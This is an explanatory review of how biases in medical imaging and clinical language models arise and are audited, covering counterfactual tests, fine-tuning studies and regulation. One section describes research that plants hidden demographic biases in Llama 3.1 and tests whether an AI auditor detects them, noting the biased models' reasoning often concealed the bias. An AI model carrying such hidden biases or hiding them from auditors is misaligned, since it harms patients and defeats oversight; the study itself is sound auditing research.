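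A larger test set does not help, because it will contain the same errors. The hospital needs better labels, at least for a random sample of patients. It could use a more reliable test, such as a CT scan, or ask several radiologists to read the images again without seeing the original report. Ceccon and colleagues could measure the full harm of mislabelling women's X-rays only because they had left the test labels unaltered.

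Sometimes the label records the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 study of software that many US health systems used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The software predicted a patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had historically received less care, so they cost less, and the software gave them lower scores than White patients who were equally ill. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed this bias.

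### Comparing groups inside the model

Another method is to examine the features the model computes for each image. Glocker and colleagues studied networks that produce 1,024 features per X-ray. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and compared how the patients in each group were distributed along the first four directions.

The study used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare two distributions. The test statistic is the largest difference, at any point, between the shares of the two groups that fall below that point. If 70% of women and 40% of men fall below some point, the statistic is at least 0.30. If the distributions are identical, it is zero.

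The method needs no disease labels, so an auditor can apply it to a pre-trained model before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used the method to compare Google's chest X-ray model with one trained on CheXpert.

A clear separation means that the features contain information related to the group, but not necessarily that the last layer uses that information to diagnose disease or that the model makes more mistakes for either group. The separation may also reflect age or a real difference in disease. With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. For 20,000 independent X-rays in each group, a statistic of about 0.014 is enough. Finding no difference is not conclusive either, because the last layer could rely on a direction in which the features vary only slightly.

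### Filling in the blanks

An auditor can test a language model for bias by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a hidden word for different patients, as *Hurtful Words* and Soetan's audit of ClinicalBERT did.

A model might give the word "aggressive" a probability of 0.4% in "The patient is a Black man who was ___ on arrival" and 0.2% when the patient is White. The natural log of the ratio, log 2 or about 0.69, measures how much more strongly the model links the word to Black patients than to White patients. An auditor averages this over many sentences, because rewording a single sentence can change the result.

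The method needs few resources and no patient outcomes, and it can be run on the same sentences before and after fine-tuning, which helps trace where an association came from. But it does not measure decisions, and doubling a tiny probability may never change what the model writes or recommends. The scores are also ambiguous, since a word may be more common in one group's notes because doctors describe those patients unfairly or because the patients have a different mix of illnesses.

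### Changing one detail of a case

A counterfactual test comes closer to clinical decisions. The auditor writes a short patient history, called a vignette, and makes a second version with a single detail changed, such as "man" to "woman". The model is asked for a diagnosis or treatment for both versions. Since nothing else differs, any consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

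Suppose the recommended treatment changes in 14 of 200 pairs, with the man getting the stronger treatment in 11 and the woman in 3. If each change were equally likely to favor either sex, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time, so the evidence for bias against women is suggestive but weak. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the auditor should run each version through the model several times to see how often the answer changes when the input stays the same.

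Not every consistent difference is a bias. Rheumatoid arthritis, for instance, is more common in women, so a good model may suggest it sooner when the patient is a woman. A clinician therefore has to decide in advance which details should not affect the answer.

A model can also pass the test and still be unfair. If women's heart attacks have different symptoms from men's, a model that ignores sex could recognise women's heart attacks less often, but changing "man" to "woman" in a typical male case would not reveal this. Real notes also contain many indirect clues to who a patient is, such as language or insurance, and a test that changes only the stated race does not measure their effect.

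### Tracing a gap to its source

None of these methods alone shows whether a bias came from pre-training or fine-tuning. To find out, the hospital needs to compare its model with others that differ in only one respect. It can test the original pre-trained model, a model of the same design trained from scratch on the hospital's data, and the pre-trained model fine-tuned on balanced data. It can also train a model from scratch on the balanced data, so that both starting points are tested with both datasets.

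Suppose the gap in false negative rate between women and men is as follows:

| | Hospital's data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 12 points | 4 points |
| Trained from scratch | 8 points | 1 point |

Balancing the data reduces the gap by 8 points in the fine-tuned model and by 7 in the model trained without pre-training. Skipping pre-training reduces it by only 4 points with the skewed data and 3 with the balanced data. Most of the gap therefore comes from the fine-tuning data. The hospital would have to measure amplification separately.

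Without the fourth version, an auditor could underestimate the effect of both sources when either one alone is enough to produce the bias, as in Steed and colleagues' toxicity experiment.

Testing the original model is useful but less decisive. Many pre-trained models cannot diagnose anything until someone adds a last layer, and the data used to train that layer can introduce its own bias. A gap that stays the same size after fine-tuning might still involve different patients, so the auditor should check whether the two models miss the same people. A small gap before fine-tuning does not rule out inheritance either, because some of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues traced to pre-training barely appeared until after fine-tuning.

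Training from scratch also usually gives a less accurate model, which can change the gap for reasons unrelated to bias. Because chance affects every training run, the hospital should train each version several times and compare the averages.

Glocker and colleagues made a simpler swap with real models, testing one trained on CheXpert and one trained on MIMIC-CXR on each other's patients. The false positive rate for "no finding" in Black patients was 23% on the CheXpert test set and 25% on the MIMIC-CXR test set, whichever model was used. This suggests that much of the gap came from the make-up of the test sets, though both training sets could also have the same flaw. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 foundation models on 17 collections of medical images and found that the same disparities tended to recur across models within a given collection. That points towards the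 data, but some groups' disease may also be harder for any model to detect.

### Testing the audit on a known bias

No one can be certain which biases an audit of a real model has missed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) avoided this problem in *How to Train Your Model Organism* by planting biases in the language model Llama 3.1 and checking whether an auditor could find them.

Researchers used adapters to train versions of a clinical model with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, recommending aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they wrote 1,500 training cases that rewarded the biased answer and 500 that changed the patient's group and rewarded the correct answer. In half of the 1,500 cases, the biased answer was also medically correct, so the model could learn the bias without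 becoming bad at medicine.

A counterfactual test checked whether the training had worked. To count as having the arthritis bias, a model had to choose arthritis in at least 75% of the test questions about women and at most 5% of those about other patients. The original model's figures were 4% and 2%. Of the 603 trained versions, 163 passed the test, each for the bias it was trained to have.

The auditor was another language model. It received ten of the biased model's answers and could then query that model for up to 15 turns, including with new cases it wrote itself. A third language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. The auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias.

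The biased models' written reasoning seems to explain much of the difference. When they gave a biased answer, the models with the racial bias cited the patient's race in 79% of cases, those with the gender bias cited gender in 44%, and those with the age bias cited age in 9%. Across all the models, the more often a model's reasoning revealed the bias, the better the auditor did (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who relies on a model's explanations may therefore miss a bias that they don't mention.

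The counterfactual test had already shown that these models chose aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of others. The age bias was therefore not hard to detect, but the auditor had to think to vary the patient's age. It also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it could only question the model. Varying patient details one at a time from a fixed list would probably have revealed more.

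Access to the model's internal activity did not always help the auditor. All three tools that Wang and colleagues tried improved the search for the racial bias, but one of them, which pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. In one case, it caused the model to mention lithium, a drug that was not in the patient's history, and the auditor then looked for a bias involving bipolar disorder and never tested age.

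These results come from one fairly small model answering exam-style questions, and biases that arise by accident may be less clear-cut than planted ones. All 163 models had a planted bias, so the scores don't measure how often the auditor would flag a fair model as biased.

Roy and colleagues did a similar experiment with artificial patient records. They built a test to determine whether gaps were caused by stand-ins for a patient's group, such as neighbourhood, or by bad labels. The test was right in all 144 cases when they specified the correct stand-in columns. When they specified the wrong columns, it identified none of the 48 gaps that the stand-ins had caused, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

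### What regulators ask developers to measure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic AI as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. Even final guidance does not bind developers. In August, the FDA (2026) also requested comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, but the paper does not require developers to measure anything.

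Published information about subgroups is scarce. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% of the devices provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination, and to document how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to serve. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reported that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act does not set a maximum fairness gap or a minimum number of patients per subgroup.

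## Medical imaging: does balanced fine-tuning remove inherited bias?

If a medical model inherits much of its bias, the gap between patient groups after fine-tuning on balanced data should depend on which pre-trained model was used. That choice should hardly matter if the bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data. Chest X-rays give the most direct test, because several teams have fine-tuned different pre-trained models on the same collection, CheXpert. On balance, their results suggest that some inherited bias survives, but the differences between pre-trained models are small, and chance could explain many of them.

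### Google's chest X-ray model

Google trained its chest X-ray foundation model first on ordinary photographs, then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, over 700,000 of them from India. Google did not release the weights. Developers send in an image and get back its features, so they can train new layers on those features but cannot change the model itself.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, a 2023 study from Imperial College London, tested the model on CheXpert, using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The researchers trained three classifiers on the model's frozen features, one with a single layer and two with several. For the baseline, they took a conventional network pre-trained on photographs and fine-tuned all its weights on the same CheXpert training images.

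The researchers first used the method from Glocker and colleagues' earlier study to examine each model's features along the three directions of greatest variation, which mostly reflected disease. In each direction, they compared men with women and each pair of three racial groups, for a total of 12 comparisons. Ten showed a significant difference in Google's model and four did in the baseline. Men and women differed in all three directions in Google's model but in none in the baseline. The result held when the researchers kept only one X-ray per patient. However, such differences do not necessarily affect diagnosis.

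The diagnostic results therefore matter more. The researchers again set thresholds for a 20% false positive rate overall, then scored each group by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With Google's model, the score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below the cross-group average for women, and the score for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below it for Black patients. These differences are relative, so if the average score were 0.60, a score 11% lower would be about 0.53. The gaps were substantially larger than the baseline's, although the baseline had also missed more effusions in Black patients than in White patients in earlier tests by Glocker and colleagues.

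The comparison cannot establish whether Google's pre-training caused the larger gaps, because the researchers trained all of the baseline's weights on CheXpert's images but kept Google's model frozen. The classifiers built on Google's features were also less accurate overall, and much less accurate at detecting an enlarged heart, so the features may simply have suited CheXpert poorly. The researchers accept that freezing may partly explain the gaps, and they could not trace where the bias came from.

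The study is a useful warning for hospitals that can obtain only a model's features. It does not show what would have happened under full fine-tuning or with balanced data.

### Pre-training on photographs or on X-rays

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) removed the first of those problems in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* by fine-tuning every weight. They took six pre-trained models, three trained on photographs and three on chest X-rays, and fine-tuned each on the same CheXpert training images. They measured each model's average AUC over 14 labels, using test sets in which each disease was equally common in every group.

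The six models form three pairs. In two pairs, the models have the same design and pre-training method, so they differ mainly in the kind of image used for pre-training. One of these methods, MAE, trains a model to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In the third pair, the pre-training method differs as well.

X-ray pre-training gave higher accuracy, but it also gave larger gaps by both sex and race in all three pairs. The table shows the results for MAE and for each ensemble of three models. Gaps are in points of AUC, where one point is 0.01.

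| Pre-training | AUC | Gap between sexes | Gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, photographs | 0.793 | 0.92 | 2.77 |
| MAE, two X-ray collections | 0.814 | 1.29 | 2.82 |
| Three photograph models together | 0.804 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Three X-ray models together | 0.816 | 1.39 | 3.12 |

Some of the extra accuracy may arise because the pre-training data for all three X-ray models included CheXpert images. A hospital whose X-rays look different from those images might gain less.

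Khan and colleagues also measured the effect of freezing. With frozen features, the MAE model pre-trained on photographs had an AUC of 0.667 and a gap of 2.59 points between the sexes. Full fine-tuning raised its AUC to 0.793 and cut the gap to 0.92. The gap between racial groups fell less, from 3.00 to 2.77. Freezing can therefore widen gaps even in a model pre-trained only on photographs, which supports the suspicion that freezing accounts for some of the gap in Google's model.

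CheXpert's patients are 78% White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. To balance the training data, Khan and colleagues discarded images of White and Asian patients until each group had as many images as the Black patients. Going by those percentages, this would have left about 16,000 of the 76,205 training images. After fine-tuning on the balanced set, all the pre-trained models had smaller racial gaps than a network trained from scratch on the same images. The X-ray version of MAE improved the most; with the full training set, it had been less fair by race than the network trained from scratch. But the models pre-trained on photographs still had smaller gaps in most comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that balanced fine-tuning helps but cannot completely remove bias from pre-training.

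The network trained from scratch had no inherited bias, yet it had the largest racial gap of all after balancing. This is a counterexample to their reasoning that any gap left after balancing must come mainly from pre-training. Something else must produce much of the gap, such as errors in the labels or disease that is harder to see in some patients. Only the difference between one pre-trained model and another can count as evidence of inheritance.

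Balancing also shrank the training set by almost four fifths, so Khan and colleagues warn against comparing the gaps before and after balancing. Training on a random sample of 16,000 images with the original racial mix would have separated the effect of balance from that of size.

The X-ray models also had shorter fine-tuning. They learned the task faster, so Khan and colleagues gave two of them 100 passes through the data, against 200 for their photograph counterparts. The third X-ray model had 20, against 30 for its counterpart. Fewer passes leave less opportunity to overwrite what a model inherited, which might account for part of the difference in results.

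### Could chance explain the differences?

Khan and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, but the margin of error can be roughly estimated. About 7% of the 38,240 test X-rays, or 2,700, should belong to Black patients. If a disease appears in a tenth of them and the model's AUC is 0.80, a standard formula gives a margin of about 3 points either way for that group. Averaging over 14 labels reduces the margin by an amount that is hard to estimate, because the labels share the same patients. A gap of about 3 points between racial groups could therefore be partly noise, and noise could also affect which group scores higher. In addition, subtracting the worst score from the best gives a positive number even when the groups do not really differ.

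Comparisons between models are more precise, because every model was tested on the same patients and much of the noise cancels. The two MAE models' racial gaps still differ by only 0.05 points. Pre-training settings made a bigger difference. When Khan and colleagues lengthened one X-ray model's pre-training from 200 to 800 passes, its racial gap fell from 3.56 to 3.03 points. The gap between the sexes is more likely to be real, since each sex has many more patients and the X-ray models' gap was 0.4 to 0.6 points larger.

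Before balancing, the photograph model was also consistently fairer, in all six comparisons (three pairs, two characteristics each). If the comparisons were independent and either model were equally likely to be fairer, all six would agree about 3% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, so the true probability of agreement by chance is higher.

The best evidence of inherited bias is probably the pattern by race. The models pre-trained on X-rays did better than their own average on White and Asian patients, while those pre-trained on photographs did better than theirs on Black patients. All six models had the same fine-tuning data, so that data alone cannot explain the difference. The pattern by sex, however, suggests a cause in CheXpert or in the task itself, because all six models did worse on women, including the three that had not been trained on X-rays before fine-tuning.

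### Does the gap follow the model or the dataset?

In a larger comparison, the FairMedFM benchmark, Jin and colleagues found that different models tended to show the same disparities on a given collection of images. With frozen-feature fine-tuning, all 11 models tested on MIMIC-CXR had a higher AUC for women, by 0.3 to 2.5 points, while all 11 had a higher AUC for men on FairVLMed10k, a collection of eye images, by 1.4 to 5.8 points.

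In those two collections, the direction of the gap therefore depended on the dataset, while its size varied at least fourfold between models. A hospital working with the eye images could have made the gap much smaller by choosing a different pre-trained model, but it could not have reversed it.

On CheXpert, the direction of the gap between men and women depended on the model. Seven models had a higher AUC for women and four for men. CLIP, trained on general images and captions, scored 0.9 points higher for men, while C2L, trained on X-rays, scored 1.5 points higher for women. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that all six of their models did worse on women. The two teams fine-tuned differently, one freezing the features and the other training the whole model, and such choices can evidently reverse a gap of only about one point.

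Jin and colleagues found no model significantly fairer than the rest across collections. This is weak evidence that the pre-trained model doesn't matter, because they had only nine collections and several were tiny. The average gap they report for classification is above 5 points, but some of the largest gaps come from a set of 305 lung scans, where CLIP's gap was 23 points with a standard deviation of 19 over three runs.

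Averaged over three collections, rebalancing by sex barely changed the gap, which went from 0.53 to 0.56 points with frozen features and from 1.95 to 1.86 with LoRA. This doesn't show that balanced fine-tuning failed, because the published gaps are the average AUC for one sex minus the average for the other. Results favour women on MIMIC-CXR and men on the eye images, so the two biases partly cancel in the average. Rebalancing could have narrowed both gaps, or widened both, without much effect on these figures.

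### FairTune: choosing which weights to train

If both freezing and full fine-tuning have drawbacks, a developer could look for something in between. *FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) starts from a problem that affects many attempts to train fair models. A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly, and a penalty for unequal errors on those images then has no effect. The gap in accuracy between groups of patients appears only on new images.

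FairTune therefore judges fairness on images held out from training. The network has 12 blocks with three kinds of component in each, which gives 36 components that a developer can either train or freeze. After fine-tuning, each weight is

pre-trained weight + m × change,

where m is 1 if its component is trainable and 0 if it is frozen.

The 36 switches can be set in about 69 billion ways, so a search program tries a small selection. For each setting, it fine-tunes the network in the ordinary way and measures the AUC of the worst-served group on the held-out images. It uses the results to choose which settings to try next, abandons unpromising ones early and keeps the best one. A separate test set provides the final score.

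Dutt and colleagues ran 14 tests on seven medical image datasets, each test covering one characteristic, such as age or skin type. Every version of the network started from ImageNet pre-training except the one trained from scratch.

| Method | Overall AUC | AUC of worst-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.681 | 0.640 | 6.6 points |
| Frozen features | 0.781 | 0.734 | 7.1 points |
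| Full fine-tuning | 0.799 | 0.767 | 4.6 points |
| Only attention layers trained | 0.815 | 0.779 | 5.7 points |
| FairTune | 0.857 | 0.831 | 3.6 points |

Compared with full fine-tuning, FairTune improved results for the worst-served group in all 14 tests and narrowed the gap between groups in 10. On CheXpert, the gap between the sexes grew from 2.3 to 3.2 points because the better-served sex gained more. The CheXpert model is therefore fairer if judged by results for the worst-served sex, but less fair if judged by the gap.

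Most of the worst-served group's gain came from the search itself rather than from aiming at fairness. When Dutt and colleagues repeated the search on five of the collections with overall AUC as the target, that group's AUC still rose from 0.751 under full fine-tuning to 0.804, compared with 0.822 when the search targeted the group directly. However, the gap fell from 3.7 to 3.4 points with the fairness target but rose to 5.0 with overall AUC as the target.

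The best components to freeze varied between datasets and characteristics, with no simple rule, so a hospital would have to run its own search. On one dataset of skin images, the search took 48 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about one hour for a single ordinary fine-tuning run and 14 for a carefully tuned one. The main results have no confidence intervals, and one dataset has only 420 images.

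Every fine-tuned version in FairTune started from the same pre-trained model, so the study does not test inheritance. But the gap changed while the pre-trained model and the training images stayed the same, so neither alone determines the gap.

### SWiFT: correcting a model that is already biased

In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether balanced data can remove a bias a model already has. They trained networks to diagnose skin lesions or collapsed lungs, then tried to reduce the networks' bias with a second, shorter round of training on a smaller, balanced set of images. They tested the resulting networks on images from other sources. One method they compared was plain fine-tuning of all the weights on the balanced set.

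The table gives the unfairness score for one type of network. The score combines the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, and a score of zero means no difference.

| Characteristic and test images | Before correction | Balanced fine-tuning | SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Skin tone, DDI | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Age, CheXpert | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
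| Age, NIH chest X-rays | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| Sex, CheXpert | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Balanced fine-tuning did almost nothing to reduce the bias, and the score on the DDI images got worse. Salman and colleagues found something similar for age and gender in faces. In both cases, the model had already learned the bias while training on the same task, and such bias is probably harder to remove than bias from general pre-training.

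The test made it hard for balanced data to remove the bias, though. The second round of training lasted only a tenth as long as the first and used at most a quarter as many images. A developer who fine-tunes a foundation model for a new task would usually train for longer. The test images also came from elsewhere, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the image collections that rebalancing the training data could not fix.

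SWiFT uses the same balanced images in a different way. It first estimates, for each weight, how strongly a small change would affect the unfairness of the model and how strongly it would affect the accuracy of its predictions. After rescaling the two estimates, it calculates

mask = tanh(importance for bias ÷ importance for prediction),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any positive number into the range from 0 to 1. A weight that matters three times as much for bias as for prediction gets a mask of 0.995. One that matters three times as much for prediction gets 0.32.

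Training then has two steps. The first step freezes the last layer and trains the rest of the network, mainly to reduce the unfairness score. It multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's mask, so weights that matter mostly for diagnosis change less. The second step sets the last-layer weights most tied to bias to zero and retrains that layer, mainly for accuracy.

The skin tone results look impressive, but they start from a poor model, whose AUC on the Fitzpatrick-17k images was only 0.586 before correction and 0.668 afterwards. The chest X-ray networks were much better, with an AUC of 0.871 on CheXpert. SWiFT halved the age score on one type of chest X-ray network, but on a second type it lowered the score only from 0.048 to 0.042, well within the variation between training runs. Yan and colleagues have good evidence that targeted correction can beat simple rebalancing, but the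 size of the benefit depends heavily on the network.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

A performance gap between groups can shrink because the model gets better for the worst-served group or because it gets worse for everyone else. Researchers call the second outcome levelling down. Dutt and colleagues cite critics who argue that it violates a doctor's duties to benefit patients and avoid harming them.

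In their results on a collection of skin images, a network trained from scratch had a gap of 1.6 points between skin types, compared with 3.8 for full fine-tuning. But its lowest AUC for any skin type was 0.723, compared with 0.949 for full fine-tuning. Anyone choosing the model with the smaller gap would have picked the one that performed far worse for both groups.

Methods designed to improve fairness can also narrow gaps between groups by making the model perform worse. One method in Jin and colleagues' benchmark penalises a model when its features reveal the patient's sex. Added to LoRA, it cut the average gap from 1.95 to 0.62 points by lowering the AUC from 0.833 to 0.801 for women and from 0.813 to 0.807 for men. Yan and colleagues tested a method that deletes the weights most associated with bias. On one set of skin images, it lowered the unfairness score for sex from 0.031 to 0.018,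 but overall AUC fell from 0.788 to 0.691.

This objection does not apply to FairTune's average results, since the worst-served group gained 6.4 points over full fine-tuning. It also does not apply to SWiFT in the one chest X-ray test where Yan and colleagues report results for the worst-served of several age bands. The AUC for that band rose from 0.813 to 0.825, though the gap between the best- and worst-served bands narrowed only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.8 points.

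Another way to narrow a gap by improving results for the worst-served group is to add data for that group. *FairGen* (2026) describes training on artificial medical images as well as real ones. In one test, this raised the AUC for men, the worse-served group, from 0.71 to 0.74, close to the AUC for women. Khan and colleagues instead balanced their data by discarding most of the images of White and Asian patients. That risks levelling down, because the groups that lose images may lose accuracy and the smallest group gains no new examples.

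### When the number of labelled cases matters more

Discarding images is particularly harmful when a hospital has few patients with the disease. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) varied the number of positive cases and the age mix separately. They fully fine-tuned models on patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or a mixture. At each size, all three training sets had the same numbers of positive and negative images.

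The main chest X-ray test used EVA-X, a model that specialises in chest X-rays, to detect an enlarged heart. There were always 5,000 negative images. Scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model ranks patients with the disease at the top of its list. The test set was the same throughout and included both age groups.

| Positive training images | Younger only | Older only | Mixed |
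|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.538 |
| 500 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.654 |

With 100 positive images, both single-age sets did significantly better than the mixture. With 300, the mixture beat the younger-only set by 0.030. With 500, the mixture did not differ significantly from either single-age set.

It is odd that fine-tuning on a mixture of the two age groups worked less well than fine-tuning on either group alone. Perhaps about 50 cases from each group are too few to learn how the disease looks in either, while 100 from one group are enough to learn something that carries over to the other. But one unlucky training run could produce the same result. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test patients, and they acknowledge that this leaves out variation between training runs.

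The pattern did not generalise well either. As the number of positive cases grew, EVA-X shifted towards doing better with younger patients' images, while DINOv3, a general-purpose model, shifted towards older patients' images. On retinal photographs, with 100 to 400 positive cases, both the specialist model and DINOv3 shifted towards older patients' images. For the specialist model, the mixture was significantly better than the older-only set at 300 positive images, but not at 100 or 400.

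The study measured overall performance more than fairness, so it cannot show whether balanced data remove inherited bias. It does show that the effect of a training set's make-up can change or even reverse when the number of positive cases rises from 100 to 500. Comparing a large skewed set with a small balanced one, as Khan and colleagues did, therefore mixes the effects of size and make-up, which may work in different directions.

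Training separately for each group may still work in other settings. In *Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Bone and colleagues (2025) predicted heart disease and dementia by pre-training a model on the majority groups and then fine-tuning it on each smaller group. They report better results than other fairness methods in every group, including some very small ones. This may be partly because their approach keeps all the majority's data.

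### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would vary pre-training and fine-tuning separately and hold everything else constant. A team would pre-train two copies of the same network on equally large sets of chest X-rays, one skewed towards some groups and the other balanced. It would then fine-tune each copy on a skewed set and, separately, on a balanced set with the same number of images and positive cases. Networks trained from scratch on each fine-tuning set would again serve as a comparison.

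Two studies address parts of this question. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied the share of each group while training a last layer on 16,000 MIMIC-CXR images, using frozen features from two foundation models. But the models differ in design and training method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of skewed pre-training. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, a study of artificial scans, varied the patient mix in pre-training. Its results favour the view that models inherit bias from pre-training, although artificial scans may not carry the same biases as real ones.

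The team would need to run the experiment with both frozen features and full fine-tuning, because Gupta and colleagues say it is poorly understood how that choice affects different patient groups. The team would also need fine-tuning sets of several sizes, from a few hundred images to tens of thousands, and perhaps ten training runs for each combination.

The test set would have to be large, with labels that do not depend on the original radiology reports. If the AUC is 0.80 and one patient in ten has the disease, measuring one group's AUC to within 0.01 takes nearly 3,000 patients with the disease in that group. Comparing models on the same patients would reduce this number somewhat. The team should also record which group the model performs better on, so that chance differences in opposite directions cancel out over repeated runs.

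The bias that survives balanced fine-tuning is then

gap after skewed pre-training − gap after balanced pre-training,

with both models fine-tuned on the balanced set. If this difference shrinks to zero as the balanced set grows, a hospital can remove inherited bias by collecting enough balanced data. If it levels off above zero, the makers of the pre-trained model have to fix it. And if it is near zero from the start while both models still have a large gap, most of the bias comes from somewhere else, such as the labels, the training process or the disease itself.

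## Clinical language models: does medical training raise or lower bias?

Clinical notes record how clinicians describe patients as well as what is wrong with them, so training a language model on these notes could add bias. It could also reduce bias if the model learns to judge a case by its symptoms. Studies so far have found evidence of both effects. They cover both continued pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled medical text, and fine-tuning on labelled cases for a particular task.

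### Before and after training on hospital notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) continued pre-training SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, using notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

SciBERT already had troubling associations before this. When the researchers gave it a note about a patient who became violent and had it fill in where the patient was sent, it chose "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black patient.

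To measure the effect of the notes, they wrote sentences on eight topics, including "a 45-year-old ___ with a history of schizophrenia". They scored male and female words for the blank separately, using the log ratio that Steed and colleagues later applied to occupations. A positive score means naming the condition makes the word more likely. The table shows four of the topics.

| Topic | Men's share of patients with the condition | SciBERT: male words | SciBERT: female words | After the notes: male words | After the notes: female words |
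|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.62 | −1.25 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.87 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.41 | −0.16 | 0.08 | −0.26 |

In SciBERT, the scores for male and female words differed significantly on two of the eight topics, and the model leaned towards women on both. After training on the notes, the scores differed significantly on seven topics, all towards men. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the notes, where most of these conditions appear more often in men's records.

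That is probably not the whole explanation. Men made up about 56% of all adult patients in the disease-prediction data and 56.3% of those with diabetes, so diabetes had almost no link to sex. Yet after the extra training, naming diabetes multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about 2.9 (e to the power 0.205 + 0.865). The model also favoured male words for mental illness, although most of the patients with mental illness were women. Training may have amplified a small skew, or the wording of the notes may link these conditions to men in ways that patient counts don't show. The audit of ClinicalBERT faced the same difficulty in choosing what to compare a model with.

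### Errors on 57 prediction tasks

Next, the researchers froze the clinically trained model and trained classifiers on its features. One task was to predict death in hospital. The others were to predict 28 disease labels, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The table counts the tasks with a statistically significant gap between a group and the others.

| Group | Tasks with a gap in sensitivity | Of these, group did better in | Tasks with a gap in specificity | Of these, group did better in |
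|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 48 | 3 |

With 57 tests at the 5% level, chance would produce about three significant gaps, so the five significant gaps in sensitivity for Black patients are weak evidence. However, many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

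The largest differences were between insurance groups. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, who are ill more often. The classifiers flagged Medicare patients more readily, so they missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms. Hispanic patients had more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms. A shared threshold can produce both patterns when groups have different rates of disease. The result for sex is harder to explain this way, because men more often had the advantage in both sensitivity and specificity.

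These results do not show that training on hospital notes caused the gaps, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the 57 tasks on the original SciBERT. They also trained a version designed to encode less information about a patient's sex in its features. With this version, the number of tasks with a sensitivity gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20, and another classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the features.

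### Balanced numbers, unequal wording

*Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) argues that a language model can make more errors for one group even when the clinical data include enough patients from every group. Keeling imagines a BERT model fine-tuned to predict violence from psychiatric records. In pre-training, BERT learns that words such as "violence", "resist" and "non-compliance" are related. This improves its predictions, because such words in a patient's notes can be a warning sign of violence.

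But a 2022 study that Keeling cites found that clinicians' notes about Black patients were more likely to contain such negative descriptions. If this is partly because clinicians use harsher words for the same behaviour when the patient is Black, the model will overestimate the risk from Black patients, even though no patients are missing from the data and the labels are correct.

Suppose a dataset has 100 Black and 100 White patients, and 10 in each group later become violent. A model flags every patient whose notes contain "resisted". The word appears in the notes of 18 of the 90 non-violent Black patients and 9 of the 90 non-violent White patients, so the false positive rate is 20% for Black patients and 10% for White patients. Adding more patients of either race would not change these rates if clinicians kept writing notes the same way.

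A model with no pre-training could learn the same rule from the notes, so the example doesn't depend on pre-training. Pre-training would matter more for words that are rare in the fine-tuning data. If "defiant" never appears there but BERT represents it much like "resisted", the fine-tuned model may treat it as a warning sign too. But accurate labels could also correct BERT's associations if they overstate how well these words predict violence.

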